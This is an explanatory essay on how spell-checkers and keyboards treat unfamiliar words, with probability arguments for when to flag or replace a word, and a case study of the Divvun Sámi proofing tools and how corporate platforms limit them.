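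A study of the whole chain would have to change people's software and follow them for much longer than a single session. *Technohybridism* (2026), an overview that covers research on AI help with writing, notes that existing studies usually cover single sessions or limited samples. Researchers could recruit bilingual people who already text in both languages, record how often they use each one for a few weeks, and then randomly give them one of three keyboards: one that autocorrects in the majority language, the same keyboard with correction turned off, or one with a good word list for the minority language. The difference between the first two would show the harm done by wrong corrections, and the difference between the last two would show the benefit of right ones. The phones could count the messages in each language without storing the text.

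Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that a comparison of two groups needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 16 ÷ 0.04, or 400 people in each of the three groups and 1,200 in all. That is nearly twice as many people as answered the Irish survey, and some endangered languages have fewer than 1,200 speakers who text. People also tend to reply to a message in the language it was written in, so the researchers would have to give whole circles of friends the same keyboard, which raises the number further.

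Even a year of this would show only whether people write their language less. A language survives mainly because parents and grandparents pass it on to children, and that takes decades to observe. Past keyboard releases could provide a cheaper and longer test. Google added hundreds of languages to Gboard at different times, so researchers could compare how much people posted in each language before and after it was added. But the comparison would be open to doubt if Google tended to add languages whose online use was already growing.

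## How can a spell-checker handle an unknown word without calling it a mistake?

Marking an unknown word is a gamble. Let *p* be the chance that the word is an error, *b* the benefit to the writer of catching an error, and *c* the cost of a false alarm. On average, marking the word gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a false alarm does as much harm as catching an error does good, a checker should mark an unknown word only when it is more likely than not to be an error. If catching an error does three times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the checker should mark the word whenever the chance that it is an error is above one in four.

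Suppose Helen and Achieng each make 20 typing errors in every 1,000 words, and every error produces an unknown word. Helen also uses five correct words that are not on the word list, so 20 of her 25 unknown words are errors and *p* is 0.8. Achieng writes about her family in Kenya and uses 60 correct unlisted words, so only 20 of her 80 unknown words are errors and *p* is 0.25. If *b* and *c* are equal, underlining every unknown word gives Helen a net gain of 15 (20 − 5) and Achieng a net loss of 40 (20 − 60).

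Red lines would help Achieng only if catching one error mattered more than avoiding three false alarms. That might be true in a job application, but hardly in a text to a friend. A woman Basoah and colleagues interviewed made the same distinction when she objected to corrections in "my own little chat bubble".

A checker that marks every unknown word works as if *p*, the probability that the word is an error, were always high enough to justify a mark. Its makers can improve it by estimating *p* for each word, since *nigt* is much more likely to be an error than *Wanjiru*, or by reducing the harm a wrong mark does.

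### What the software calls the word

The easiest change would be for the menu to say "not in this dictionary" instead of "misspelled". The lookup would stay the same, and the message would be true of every unknown word.

Google came close to this in its 2024 help for Docs. It said that a red line under a word "where the spelling is not recognised" warned of "a possible misspelling", though the same text also called such words misspelled. Google's wording has since become blunter: "If you spell a word wrong, it has a red line under it." But it has also told users that its suggestions "don't represent Google's views".

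Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* also describes Auto-Correction as correcting "misspelled words", and its *Check spelling in Pages on iPhone* says that "misspelt words" get a red underline. But the command for accepting an underlined word in Pages, Apple's word processor, is "Learn Spelling", which rightly implies that the software lacked the word.

Better wording in the menu doesn't help people who never open it, because the red line already looks like a sign that the word is wrong. A participant in Basoah's study said that the line sorts language into correct and incorrect. Another objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

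### A quieter mark

A checker could keep the red line for likely errors and give other unknown words a fainter mark, such as a row of grey dots. Word already does part of this, since its "foreign" code leaves a passage alone when the computer has no dictionary for the language. Google Docs uses two colours, red for spelling and blue for grammar.

The program could sort unknown words by how close they are to common ones. *Nigt* is one letter short of *night* and would get a red line, while *Wanjiru* is not close to any English word and would get grey dots. This method would sometimes fail on short names such as *Thi*.

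A grey mark does less harm than a red line when it is wrong, but people may overlook it when it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it does 70 per cent of the good and 20 per cent of the harm. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 words if the checker treats every unknown word the same way. A caught error counts as 1 and a false alarm in red as −1.

| Mark | Helen | Achieng |
|---|---|---|
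| Red line | +15 | −40 |
| Grey dots | +13 | +2 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Helen loses little from the change, and Achieng's large loss becomes a small gain. But if the grey dots helped only half as much as a red line, Achieng would be slightly better off with no marks. The case for a neutral mark therefore depends on how often people look at it. A company could find this out by giving different versions to different users.

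### Replacing words in plain sight

Autocorrect needs much stronger evidence than an underline does, because a writer may send a message before noticing that a word has changed. A replacement is also right only if the typed word was an error and the program picks the word the writer meant. If 80 per cent of Helen's unknown words are errors, and the program picks the right correction for 90 per cent of those, only 72 per cent of its replacements will be right. If a bad replacement does four times as much harm as a good one does good, at least 80 per cent must be right to avoid doing more harm than good, so replacing every unknown word would make even Helen worse off.

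Keyboard makers can avoid some bad replacements by never giving an unlisted word a probability of zero. Suppose the keyboard that changed *Savan* to *savant* instead gave every unlisted word a prior probability of two in a billion. If someone who wants *Savan* has a 0.95 chance of typing exactly that, multiplying the two probabilities gives *Savan* a score of 0.0000000019. This is higher than the 0.000000001 for *savant*, so the keyboard keeps the name.

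The keyboard would still correct ordinary slips. If *yesterday* has a prior of 0.0002 and people mistype it as *yesterdsy* once in a thousand times, the product is 0.0000002, about a hundred times the figure for the unlisted word. But it would still change *Wil* to *will*, and it would stop correcting slips in very rare words such as *antirrhinum*, though it could mark those slips instead.

Some replacements will always be wrong, so writers need to see each one and be able to reverse it in one step. When Google (2020) added autocorrect to Docs, it put a grey dashed line under each corrected word. Writers can click on the word and choose Undo. Gboard users can reverse a correction with Backspace. In October 2025 Gboard also began to highlight the words it had changed, so that people can tap one later to restore the original, according to Android Authority's *Google is making it easier to fix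 Gboard’s most annoying auto-correct errors* (2025). Since iOS 17, the iPhone has briefly underlined corrected words, and tapping one brings up other options.

All of these help only people who notice the change. The dashed line in Docs disappears as the writer keeps typing, and Apple's underline is also temporary. The University of Portsmouth warns that Microsoft's programs may change its abbreviation *UoP* to *Up*, an ordinary word that is easy to miss when rereading. Android Authority notes that someone who presses backspace only to fix a space can undo a good correction by accident, and a writer says in another article on the site that they keep the backspace setting turned off.

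Google Docs also has an "Accept all" button in its spelling review. This works against careful checking, because one click can replace every correct name for which the program has a suggestion.

### Leaving capitalised words alone

A capital letter in the middle of an English sentence usually means a name, which is why Dyal-Chand suggested that software leave capitalised words alone. Microsoft's *Ignore uppercase words, numbers, or Internet addresses when checking spelling* describes options in Word to skip words written entirely in capital letters, words that contain numbers, and web addresses. The first option is narrower than Dyal-Chand's suggestion, because it would skip *WANJIRU* in a heading but not *Wanjiru* in a sentence.

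A spell-checker that skips unlisted words with a capital letter would miss some ordinary errors, because the first word of a sentence is capitalised, and many phone keyboards do this automatically. If sentences average 20 words, about one typing error in 20 falls on a first word. The checker could skip only capitalised words later in a sentence, but it would then mark an unlisted name at the start. It could skip that name too if the name also appeared in the middle of another sentence. It would still miss misspelled names, such as *Elizabteh*.

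Skipping capitalised words doesn't work in German, which capitalises all nouns. The checker would skip every noun, including the long compounds that its word list is most likely to lack. The rule can't work in Hindi or Arabic, whose scripts have no capitals, and it doesn't help people who text in lower case.

### Finding the right language

Many unknown words are on another language's list, and a checker could recognise them by using that list. Word can detect the language of a text, but Microsoft warns that the program needs at least a sentence, and sometimes several. Word can detect only the languages that the user has enabled. Words that two languages share, such as *centre* in British English and French, can also cause it to detect the wrong language. Office Watch, a site about Microsoft's programs, adds that Word can't distinguish British from American English, or French from Canadian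 French.

Microsoft acknowledges that Word may recognise only the default language in a sentence that mixes languages. It advises writers to add words from the other languages to a dictionary, to select them and set their language by hand, or to turn off checking for that passage.

In an anonymous 2020 post on Microsoft's support forum, someone described writing an essay in Indonesian with many English words, which Word underlined in red even though automatic language detection was on. Checri (2025) raised the problem again in *MS Word does not detect language automatically when proofing*. A volunteer moderator replied that detection "has certain limitations" and suggested a separate paragraph style for each language, which doesn't help with a sentence that mixes them.

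Stark (2023) reports in *How to Actually Modify the Language List in Word* that setting the language by hand reduces the number of red lines in his field, biblical studies, where documents often contain several languages. He avoids automatic detection because it gave bad results with Greek accents. But each language he selects stays at the top of Word's language menu, and to remove one he has to edit the Windows registry, a database of system settings.

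Detecting the language of each phrase would suit these writers better. In *We're making arros con pollo tonight*, the writer has misspelled *arroz*, Spanish for "rice". An English checker may mark both *arros* and *pollo* ("chicken"). A program that looks at three words at a time would find *con* and *pollo* on its Spanish list but only *con* on its English one. It would treat the phrase as Spanish, accept *pollo* and suggest *arroz* for *arros*. The method fails on a single borrowed word, which has no neighbours from its own language.

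A spell-checker can avoid calling an unfamiliar word a mistake by checking it against several word lists at once and accepting it if it appears on any of them. Apple's keyboards have handled two languages together since iOS 10 in 2016, and MacStories reported that autocorrect adjusted to the language someone was typing without a change of keyboard. According to Apple's *Add or change keyboards on iPhone*, this works for the two languages a person uses most, but not for every language. Apple's *Use three languages in one keyboard on your iPhone with iOS 18* describes a version for English and up to two Indian languages, such as Hindi and Marathi.

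Apple is also adding keyboards for Basque, Guarani, Xhosa, Zulu and several Indigenous languages of North America, including Cree and Blackfoot (Mendes, *iOS 27 brings new keyboards and typing improvements across multiple languages*). A keyboard provides a language's letters but doesn't necessarily come with a word list. Apple records language support separately for nearly 200 features (Mendes, 2026, *iOS and iPadOS 27 expand language support for several system features*), so a language can have one feature without another.

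Each word list added to a spell-checker hides some errors. *Te* is an easy typo for *the*, but it is also a word in Spanish, French and Dutch. A checker for bilingual writers could accept words from any of their languages but still mark a short word when all its neighbours belong to another language. It would still not recognise mixed words such as the Quechua *derechus*.

### Word lists that follow the writer

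A writer can stop a spell-checker from marking a particular word by adding it to a custom dictionary. Words added in the desktop version of Word are also available in the other Office programs. A new custom dictionary applies to all languages unless the user ties it to one. This is convenient for names but less so for vocabulary, because someone who adds the French word *adresse* to a dictionary for all languages will no longer see a mark when they write *adresse* for the English *address*.

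People can also install word lists made by others, so a school could give its staff a file of pupils' names. For a name that matters in only one document, Office Watch's *Word Spell Check* recommends "Ignore All", which removes the marks without adding the name to a list. The marks come back if the user tells Word to recheck the document.

These lists often aren't shared between programs. The University of Portsmouth tells staff that words added in Outlook don't automatically carry over to other Microsoft 365 apps, that Teams also uses Windows' typing settings, and that no single setting covers them all. Achieng might have to add the same names several times at work and again on her phone.

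Gboard saves words that people type, and Google's *Fix problems with Gboard* says they stay on the device. An older guide, Gadget Hacks' *12 Tips to Help You Master Gboard for Android*, describes a setting that copied learned words to a person's other Android devices through their Google account. The two sources may describe different versions of the keyboard, but they show that its makers must choose between keeping learned words on one device and letting people use them on others. Copying sends the words off the device, and they may include friends' names or the name of an illness.

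Personal lists also suit English better than languages with many word forms. If a list stores only exact forms, a Finn who adds *Wanjiru* will still see a mark under *Wanjirun*, which means "Wanjiru's".

### Learning from repeated use

Some keyboards add unknown words to their dictionaries automatically. Apple's *Edit text, Save keystrokes*, from the iOS 8.4 manual, explains that an iPhone stops making a suggestion after someone has rejected it a few times. Zellweger's *Wörterbuch von iOS zurücksetzen*, a German-language guide from September 2026, describes how the iPhone stores unknown words, such as slang and names, in its own dictionary, which the owner can reset. The learning doesn't always work. A woman in the study by Basoah and colleagues kept restoring the same words on her phone and complained, "I thought I was training you".

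Repetition is evidence that an unknown word is correct, because people rarely mistype a word the same way twice. One in four of Achieng's unknown words is an error, so the odds that any one of them is an error are 1 to 3. Suppose a correct unlisted word has an even chance of appearing again in the same document, while a slip has one chance in 50. A slip is then 25 times less likely to reappear, so when a word does appear again, the odds that it is an error fall to 1 to 75. That makes *p* about 0.013, far too low to justify a mark.

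People who believe that *definately* is correct will write it that way every time, so repetition doesn't make their unknown words any less likely to be errors. A keyboard that learns from repetition will therefore start to accept their mistakes. It could ask before learning a word that is one spelling change away from a common one, so that it would ask about *definately* but not about the name *Wanjiru*.

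Software can also take names from lists that people already keep. Android Authority includes "Suggest Contacts" among Gboard's typing settings. The setting could help the first time someone types a name, before the keyboard has learned it, but only if the name is in the phone's address book.

### Giving a reason

A checker already has the information to explain why it marked a word, such as which dictionary it used and which listed word came closest. It could tell Savan that his name is "not in the English (UK) dictionary" and "one letter from *savant*". He could quickly dismiss the mark, while someone who had meant *savant* would see the mistake. An Irish speaker whose phone was set to English would see that it was using the wrong dictionary. In its 2024 help for Docs, Google mentioned only the label "Spelling" when a writer clicked on a marked word.

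A language model could write a fuller explanation, but it might invent the reason, as GPT-4o did for a word in the Finnish *Alice*. A program that takes its explanation directly from the lookup cannot invent a reason.

Explanations take time to read, and Achieng would not want 80 of them in every 1,000 words. They work better if they appear only on request, but then people who see the red line and change the word without clicking on it won't see them.

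### What fewer marks would miss

Some people need the red lines far more than Helen and Achieng do. A writer with dyslexia, or someone writing in a second language, might make 100 errors in 1,000 words. If that person also uses 60 correct unlisted words, 100 of the 160 unknown words are errors, so *p* is 0.625 and marking them is worthwhile even if *b* and *c* are equal. These writers are also less likely to find an error unaided, which may raise *b*, but they may find it harder to recognise a false alarm, which would raise *c*. "Not in this dictionary" could be a frustrating message for someone who wants to know whether the word is right.

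Several of these practices would let more of this person's errors through. A checker that skips capitalised words will miss misspelled names, one that accepts words from several languages will miss *te* for *the*, and one that learns automatically may accept *definately* as a word. Grey dots keep every error marked but make some easier to overlook.

Other practices avoid the trade-off between raising fewer false alarms and catching more errors. A spell-checker can keep marking every unknown word but describe the mark accurately, explain it on request, and make any replacement visible and reversible in one step. Using the right language's word list removes false alarms and can also catch more errors, such as a missing accent in the Wolof *tànk*. Words that writers choose to add to the list hide few errors, provided they are spelled correctly and are not one typo away from a common word.

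The remaining practices could be settings that vary by writer. A checker could estimate *p* for each writer from how they respond to marked words. If Achieng corrects 12 of the last 50 marked words and dismisses the others, *p* is about 0.24 for her, and the checker could switch to grey dots. If Helen corrects 40 of 50, she could keep the red lines. The estimate would be too high for people who change correct words because the checker marked them, as Galletta's students did, so writers would also need a way to change the setting themselves.

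People do ask for that control. When MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reported that iPhones would show spelling and grammar suggestions system-wide as people typed, the reader with the top-rated comment hoped to be able to turn them all off. Turning them off would suit Achieng better than a red line under every unknown word, but she would lose help with her 20 real errors.

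One woman whom Basoah and colleagues interviewed suggested separate modes for everyday and academic writing, then withdrew the idea. She thought it would still be "exclusionary" to call only standard English academic. Developers could avoid this by naming the settings after how much the checker marks, such as "all unknown words" and "likely errors only".

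## Who makes spelling tools for small languages, and can people use them?

Clearer wording and less prominent error marks help only where a spell-checker already exists. For most small languages, somebody has to build one and get it into the programs people write in. The Sámi languages of northern Europe are a good example of both tasks, because one publicly funded group has worked on both since 2004 and has written frankly about the obstacles.

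### Who pays for Divvun

In 2004 the Norwegian government gave the Sámi Parliament, which represents the Sámi people of Norway, money for digital language tools. The parliament set up a group called Divvun and chose Sjur Nørstebø Moshagen to run it. Moshagen says in *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages* that the group began with North Sámi (around 25,000 speakers), Lule Sámi (1,000 to 2,000) and South Sámi (about 600). The first spell-checkers, for North and Lule Sámi, came out in December 2007. Divvun's *Press release, 10.12.2007* (2007) offered them free for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. A South Sámi spell-checker followed in 2010.

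Divvun moved to the university in Tromsø in 2011, where it works alongside the research group Giellatekno. It now has permanent funding from a Norwegian ministry and received an extra three million kroner (about €300,000) in 2022, according to High North News' *Investing in Sami Language Technology*.

A company would struggle to justify making a spell-checker for a small language. Moshagen, Pirinen and colleagues (2023), in *The GiellaLT infrastructure*, estimate that a finished spell-checker takes one person about a year. If that year cost €70,000, a figure made up for illustration, the spell-checker would cost about €156 for each of the 450 speakers of Inari Sámi, but little more than one cent for each speaker of Finnish. Inari Sámi has a spell-checker anyway, as well as keyboards, a dictionary and machine translation.

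### One description, several tools

The estimate of a year assumes that the makers use GiellaLT, the framework that Divvun and Giellatekno share. It holds files for over 130 languages, though Moshagen says in *Samisk språkteknologi i 2021* that some of these are little more than fragments. Adding a new language in its most basic form takes a minute or two, and the rest of the work is linguistic.

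For each language, linguists write one description of its word roots, endings and sound changes, using the same kind of network as the Quechua checker. They label every form that people use but the written standard excludes. A program for analysing real texts keeps these forms because it has to recognise whatever people write. The framework removes them to make the spell-checker, leaving only standard forms.

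The framework builds keyboards for phones and computers from a separate file that lists the letters in each row. It can also use this file to work out which letters are neighbours, so that the checker treats a slip to the next key as a likely error. Linguists can add other common mistakes by hand. For example, South Sámi writers often type *uvre* for *eevre* ("just, precisely"). The linguists listed this pair because counting letter changes would favour *muvre* or *duvre*.

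Grammar checkers reuse the description too, with rules that look at neighbouring words. In the faulty Lule Sámi sentence *Dån ittjij boade guossáj* ("You didn't visit"), the verb that expresses "not" has the form for "he" or "she". The rule works like this:

1. It finds a third-person form of the negative verb.
2. It searches to the left for *dån*, "you".
3. It gives up if it meets a conjunction or another verb first, because these usually start a new clause.
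4. If it finds *dån*, it marks the verb and generates the second-person form.

Divvun released its first grammar checker, for North Sámi, in 2019. In *Many shades of grammar checking*, Wiechetek, Moshagen and colleagues tested it on 226,336 words that a North Sámi linguist had corrected by hand, and about 85 per cent of its marks were right. They put precision ahead of catching every error because, in their experience, people object more to a wrong mark than to a missed error. Mitton, writing about English, worried more about missed errors.

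Sámi writers also make more errors for a checker to find. Almost nobody born before 1975 learned to read and write their Sámi language at school, because of past assimilation policies. *Supporting Language Users* (Mikkelsen and Wiechetek, 2023) describes a collection of 39,892 words by native Lule Sámi speakers that contains 4,784 errors, or about one for every eight words. Of these, 2,055 were misspellings that a spell-checker can catch, or 52 in every 1,000 words. That is more than twice Helen's rate of 20, so a Lule Sámi checker can raise more false alarms than hers and still be right most of the time.

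### Following one writer

Early spell-checkers ran on the same computer as the word processor. When office software moved into the browser, spell-checking moved to servers run by Google and Microsoft, which offered only the languages those companies supported. Moshagen says this put Sámi writers back where they were before 2007.

Suppose a teacher called Máret writes in North Sámi all day. How she gets Divvun's checker depends on where she is writing.

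| Where she writes | How she gets the checker | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word on a Windows computer | A free program, Divvun Manager, installs and updates it | Little, once she sets the document's language |
| Word on the web | An add-in from Microsoft's store | Marks in the text itself |
| Google Docs | An add-on from Google's store | Marks in the text itself |
| Phone | Divvun's keyboard app, with a checker inside | Some features of the phone's own keyboard |
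| iPad with Apple's Sámi keyboard | Not available | The checker |

The Windows route is the closest to an ordinary spell-checker. Máret can test it by typing the nonsense word *nuvviDspeller* and right-clicking to see a reply from Divvun. On a school-managed computer, an administrator has to install the checking service, then a file for each language, and handle updates. Divvun's *Sámi language technology* lists its Microsoft Office checkers as Windows only, so on a Mac she could use the free office suite LibreOffice instead.

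In the web version of Word and in Google Docs, Divvun's checker appears in a panel beside the document. Users choose a language and click a button, and they have to click again after editing because the add-in does not detect changes. Divvun blames Microsoft's and Google's plug-in systems for this. The Google Workspace Marketplace lists more than 3,000 installations of *Divvun Grammar Checker*. That is a sizeable number compared with some 30,000 Sámi speakers, but the add-on also covers Faroese, and nobody knows how many people still use it.

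Máret may not be able to install the Word add-in. According to GiellaLT's *Enabling the Divvun Grammar Checker Office add-in*, many organisations block Microsoft's add-in store for security reasons. An administrator then has to log in, search for Divvun, and choose which staff may have it. This takes a few minutes, but Máret first has to know whom to ask and then persuade them to do it.

### What the companies allow

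In 2024 Moshagen wrote that a plug-in for online office software could not underline words in red, add suggestions to the right-click menu, or find out what language a text was in. Microsoft had just relaxed the first of these limits. Its *Word JavaScript API 1.7 requirement set now available* (2024) announced in February that add-ins could mark particular words and show suggestions for them.

Microsoft's *Use annotations in your Word add-in* says that the new feature works only with a Microsoft 365 subscription, so people who bought Word outright can't use it. Word also doesn't save the marks, so the add-in has to create them again each time someone opens the document.

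Tino Didriksen, who handles Divvun's connection to Windows and Office, had asked for something better more than two years earlier. Didriksen (2022), in *Proofing Tool API (spelling, grammar, punctuation, hyphenation)*, called Microsoft's existing connections for outside checkers "fragmented and anemic". A Microsoft employee replied in March 2024, but Didriksen missed the notification and discovered the feature by chance in June 2025. He then wrote that he couldn't rely on it, because companies, schools and government offices all had permanent licences and only individuals subscribed. That is too sweeping, since GiellaLT publishes instructions for organisations on allowing the add-in through Microsoft's online administration site. But Didriksen presumably knows which licences his own customers have, and a school whose licence doesn't support the feature gets the side panel instead.

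Many Nordic schools give pupils a tablet with a separate physical keyboard. Neither Apple nor Google let other developers' keyboard apps control the physical keys, so Sámi pupils typed most letters on a Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish keyboard and used the touchscreen for the rest. In late 2023 Apple added keyboards for eight Sámi languages that work with physical keys. These have no spell-checker, and according to Moshagen in 2024, Apple did not give Divvun's checker access to text typed on them. Pupils with iPads therefore had to choose between typing comfortably and having a spell-checker.

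Smaller restrictions also create extra work. In 2021, Apple's own iPhone keyboards had an emoji key beside the space bar, but outside developers could not offer the same key, and Divvun decided that building and updating its own emoji keyboard would cost too much. Windows shows only a code for a language it doesn't recognise, and checking tools for that language won't work, so Divvun's installer first has to register the language. Moshagen calls this extra work a "minority-language tax".

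Moshagen thinks the companies mostly overlook small languages, but he accepts that some limits are there for security. Security matters because a spell-checker reads everything a person writes. Divvun's Google add-on, for example, requests permission to view and manage the document and to connect to an outside service. Moshagen has suggested certified connections for approved organisations, with a notice naming the checker's supplier. He also proposes that companies open the whole language layer of their software, including menus, and distribute communities' language packs through their app stores.

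Microsoft's *Spell Checking API* describes how developers can add their own spell-checkers to Windows for other programs to use. Microsoft would need a good reason not to allow the same in a browser.

### Open dictionaries and built-in checkers

In free software, by contrast, anyone can write a Hunspell dictionary, and Firefox, the email program Thunderbird and LibreOffice can all use it. A list kept by GiellaLT includes open Hunspell dictionaries for Komi, Tatar and Udmurt in Russia, Kabyle in Algeria, and Māori. It credits the Māori dictionary to Karaitiana Taiuru.

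Some languages need a different kind of checker, and software called Enchant lets programs use those too. A program sends every word to Enchant in the same way, and Enchant passes it to a spelling engine installed on the computer, such as Hunspell, Voikko for Finnish or Hspell for Hebrew. The text editor Emacs and several Linux programs use Enchant, so the maker of a new engine has to connect it only once.

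A school that has standardised on Word or Google Docs cannot use a LibreOffice dictionary in those programs. Pupils could write in Firefox, but they would have to find and install the dictionary first.

Support from a large company removes that step. According to GiellaLT's list, Microsoft provides the Breton and Scottish Gaelic checkers in Office 2016, and both are closed. A Gaelic teacher who finds a missing word can therefore add it to a personal dictionary or write to Microsoft, but can't correct the shared word list. Speakers also depend on Microsoft to maintain the checker. Public money gives Divvun more security, but its tools can stop working when large companies change their software. *Sámi proofing tools*, an older Divvun page, warns Mac users that the existing checker does not work in Office 2016 and that unexpected problems have delayed its replacement.

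Greenland's Language Secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, developed a spell-checker for Greenlandic, the country's official language. Tino Didriksen Consult offers it in Microsoft's store as an add-in called *Kukkuniiaat*, and Divvun's installers for desktop Word also include Greenlandic. The secretariat answers to Greenlanders for the words in its checker, but Microsoft decides how flagged words may be marked on the page.

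### Who decides what is correct?

A community that makes its own spell-checker has to choose which forms it will accept. In Senegal, the official spelling of Sereer is based on the variety of one region, Sine, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. A checker that strictly followed the official spelling would probably mark words from other regions as errors, even if Sereer speakers had built it.

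Giellagáldu, a language body for the Sámi across the Nordic countries, sets the Sámi spelling rules, not Divvun. Under an agreement with the Sámi Parliament, whatever Divvun develops belongs to the Sámi people. But the rules have gaps, especially in grammar. Lule Sámi has had its present spelling only since 1983, and its grammar books don't cover everything that people say. Mikkelsen and Wiechetek write that they "do not have the authority to determine the norm", yet may now influence Lule Sámi sentences more than anybody else.

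Mikkelsen and Wiechetek had to decide, for instance, which forms of "to be" their Lule Sámi checker should accept at the start of a sentence and which in the middle. They followed a grammar book from 1989, though they believe that dialects differ on this, that few texts follow the book's system, and that the translators of the New Testament chose another. When they tested the rule, 96 per cent of its marks were right, but the test counted any departure from the book as an error. The figure therefore measures how well the checker applies the book's system, not whether Lule Sámi speakers agree with it. They are unsure how people will take these corrections, and users can switch off any type they find annoying.

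The title of Wiechetek and Kappfjell (2023), *A South Sámi Grammar Checker for Stopping Language Change*, suggests that their checker goes further. In South Sámi the word for "not" is a verb that changes with the subject. The table shows three ways of saying "I was not".

| Form | Where people use it | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| *im lim* | The written standard | Accepts it |
| *ij lim* | Northern part of the South Sámi area | Marks it and suggests *im lim* |
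| *eedtjem lih* | Southern part | Marks it and suggests *im lim* |

The southern pattern is uncommon in written texts but frequent in speech, and Wiechetek and Kappfjell expect it to appear in more texts as more people write. Their checker will then mark the ordinary speech of more people as wrong when they write it down.

Pupils get only a few hours of South Sámi a week, and the older speakers who used to correct them are dying. Only about one speaker in ten writes the language. Without reliable feedback, Wiechetek and Kappfjell say, people "keep quiet and do not dare to write". Mikkelsen and Wiechetek add that fluent speakers often criticise Lule Sámi learners, so private corrections from a program may be easier to bear. Both papers have an author from the language community they discuss.

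The objections are harder to find. Wiechetek and Kappfjell say that the community wants to keep the traditional forms, but the wish they describe came from professional meetings of teachers and translators, who probably know those forms better than most. They also cite a study of modern texts in which adjectives had the same form before a noun and after "is" in 98.4 per cent of cases, although the older grammar often requires two different forms. They call this newer system "very stable and consistent" but still want the checker to help bring back the older one. Mikkelsen and Wiechetek themselves warn that a checker could reduce the variety of dialects among younger speakers. Moshagen reports thanks from users, one of whom wrote Divvun a poem, but there is otherwise little record of what speakers of the marked dialects think.

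The developers' case is strongest for learners who don't know which form to use and want the traditional one. It is weaker for a woman who writes *eedtjem lih* because her parents say it, and may conclude that they speak badly. The checker could treat the two cases differently without giving up the standard. Its rules already distinguish the northern pattern from the southern one, so the panel could show "southern form; the written standard is *im lim*" and leave the choice to her.
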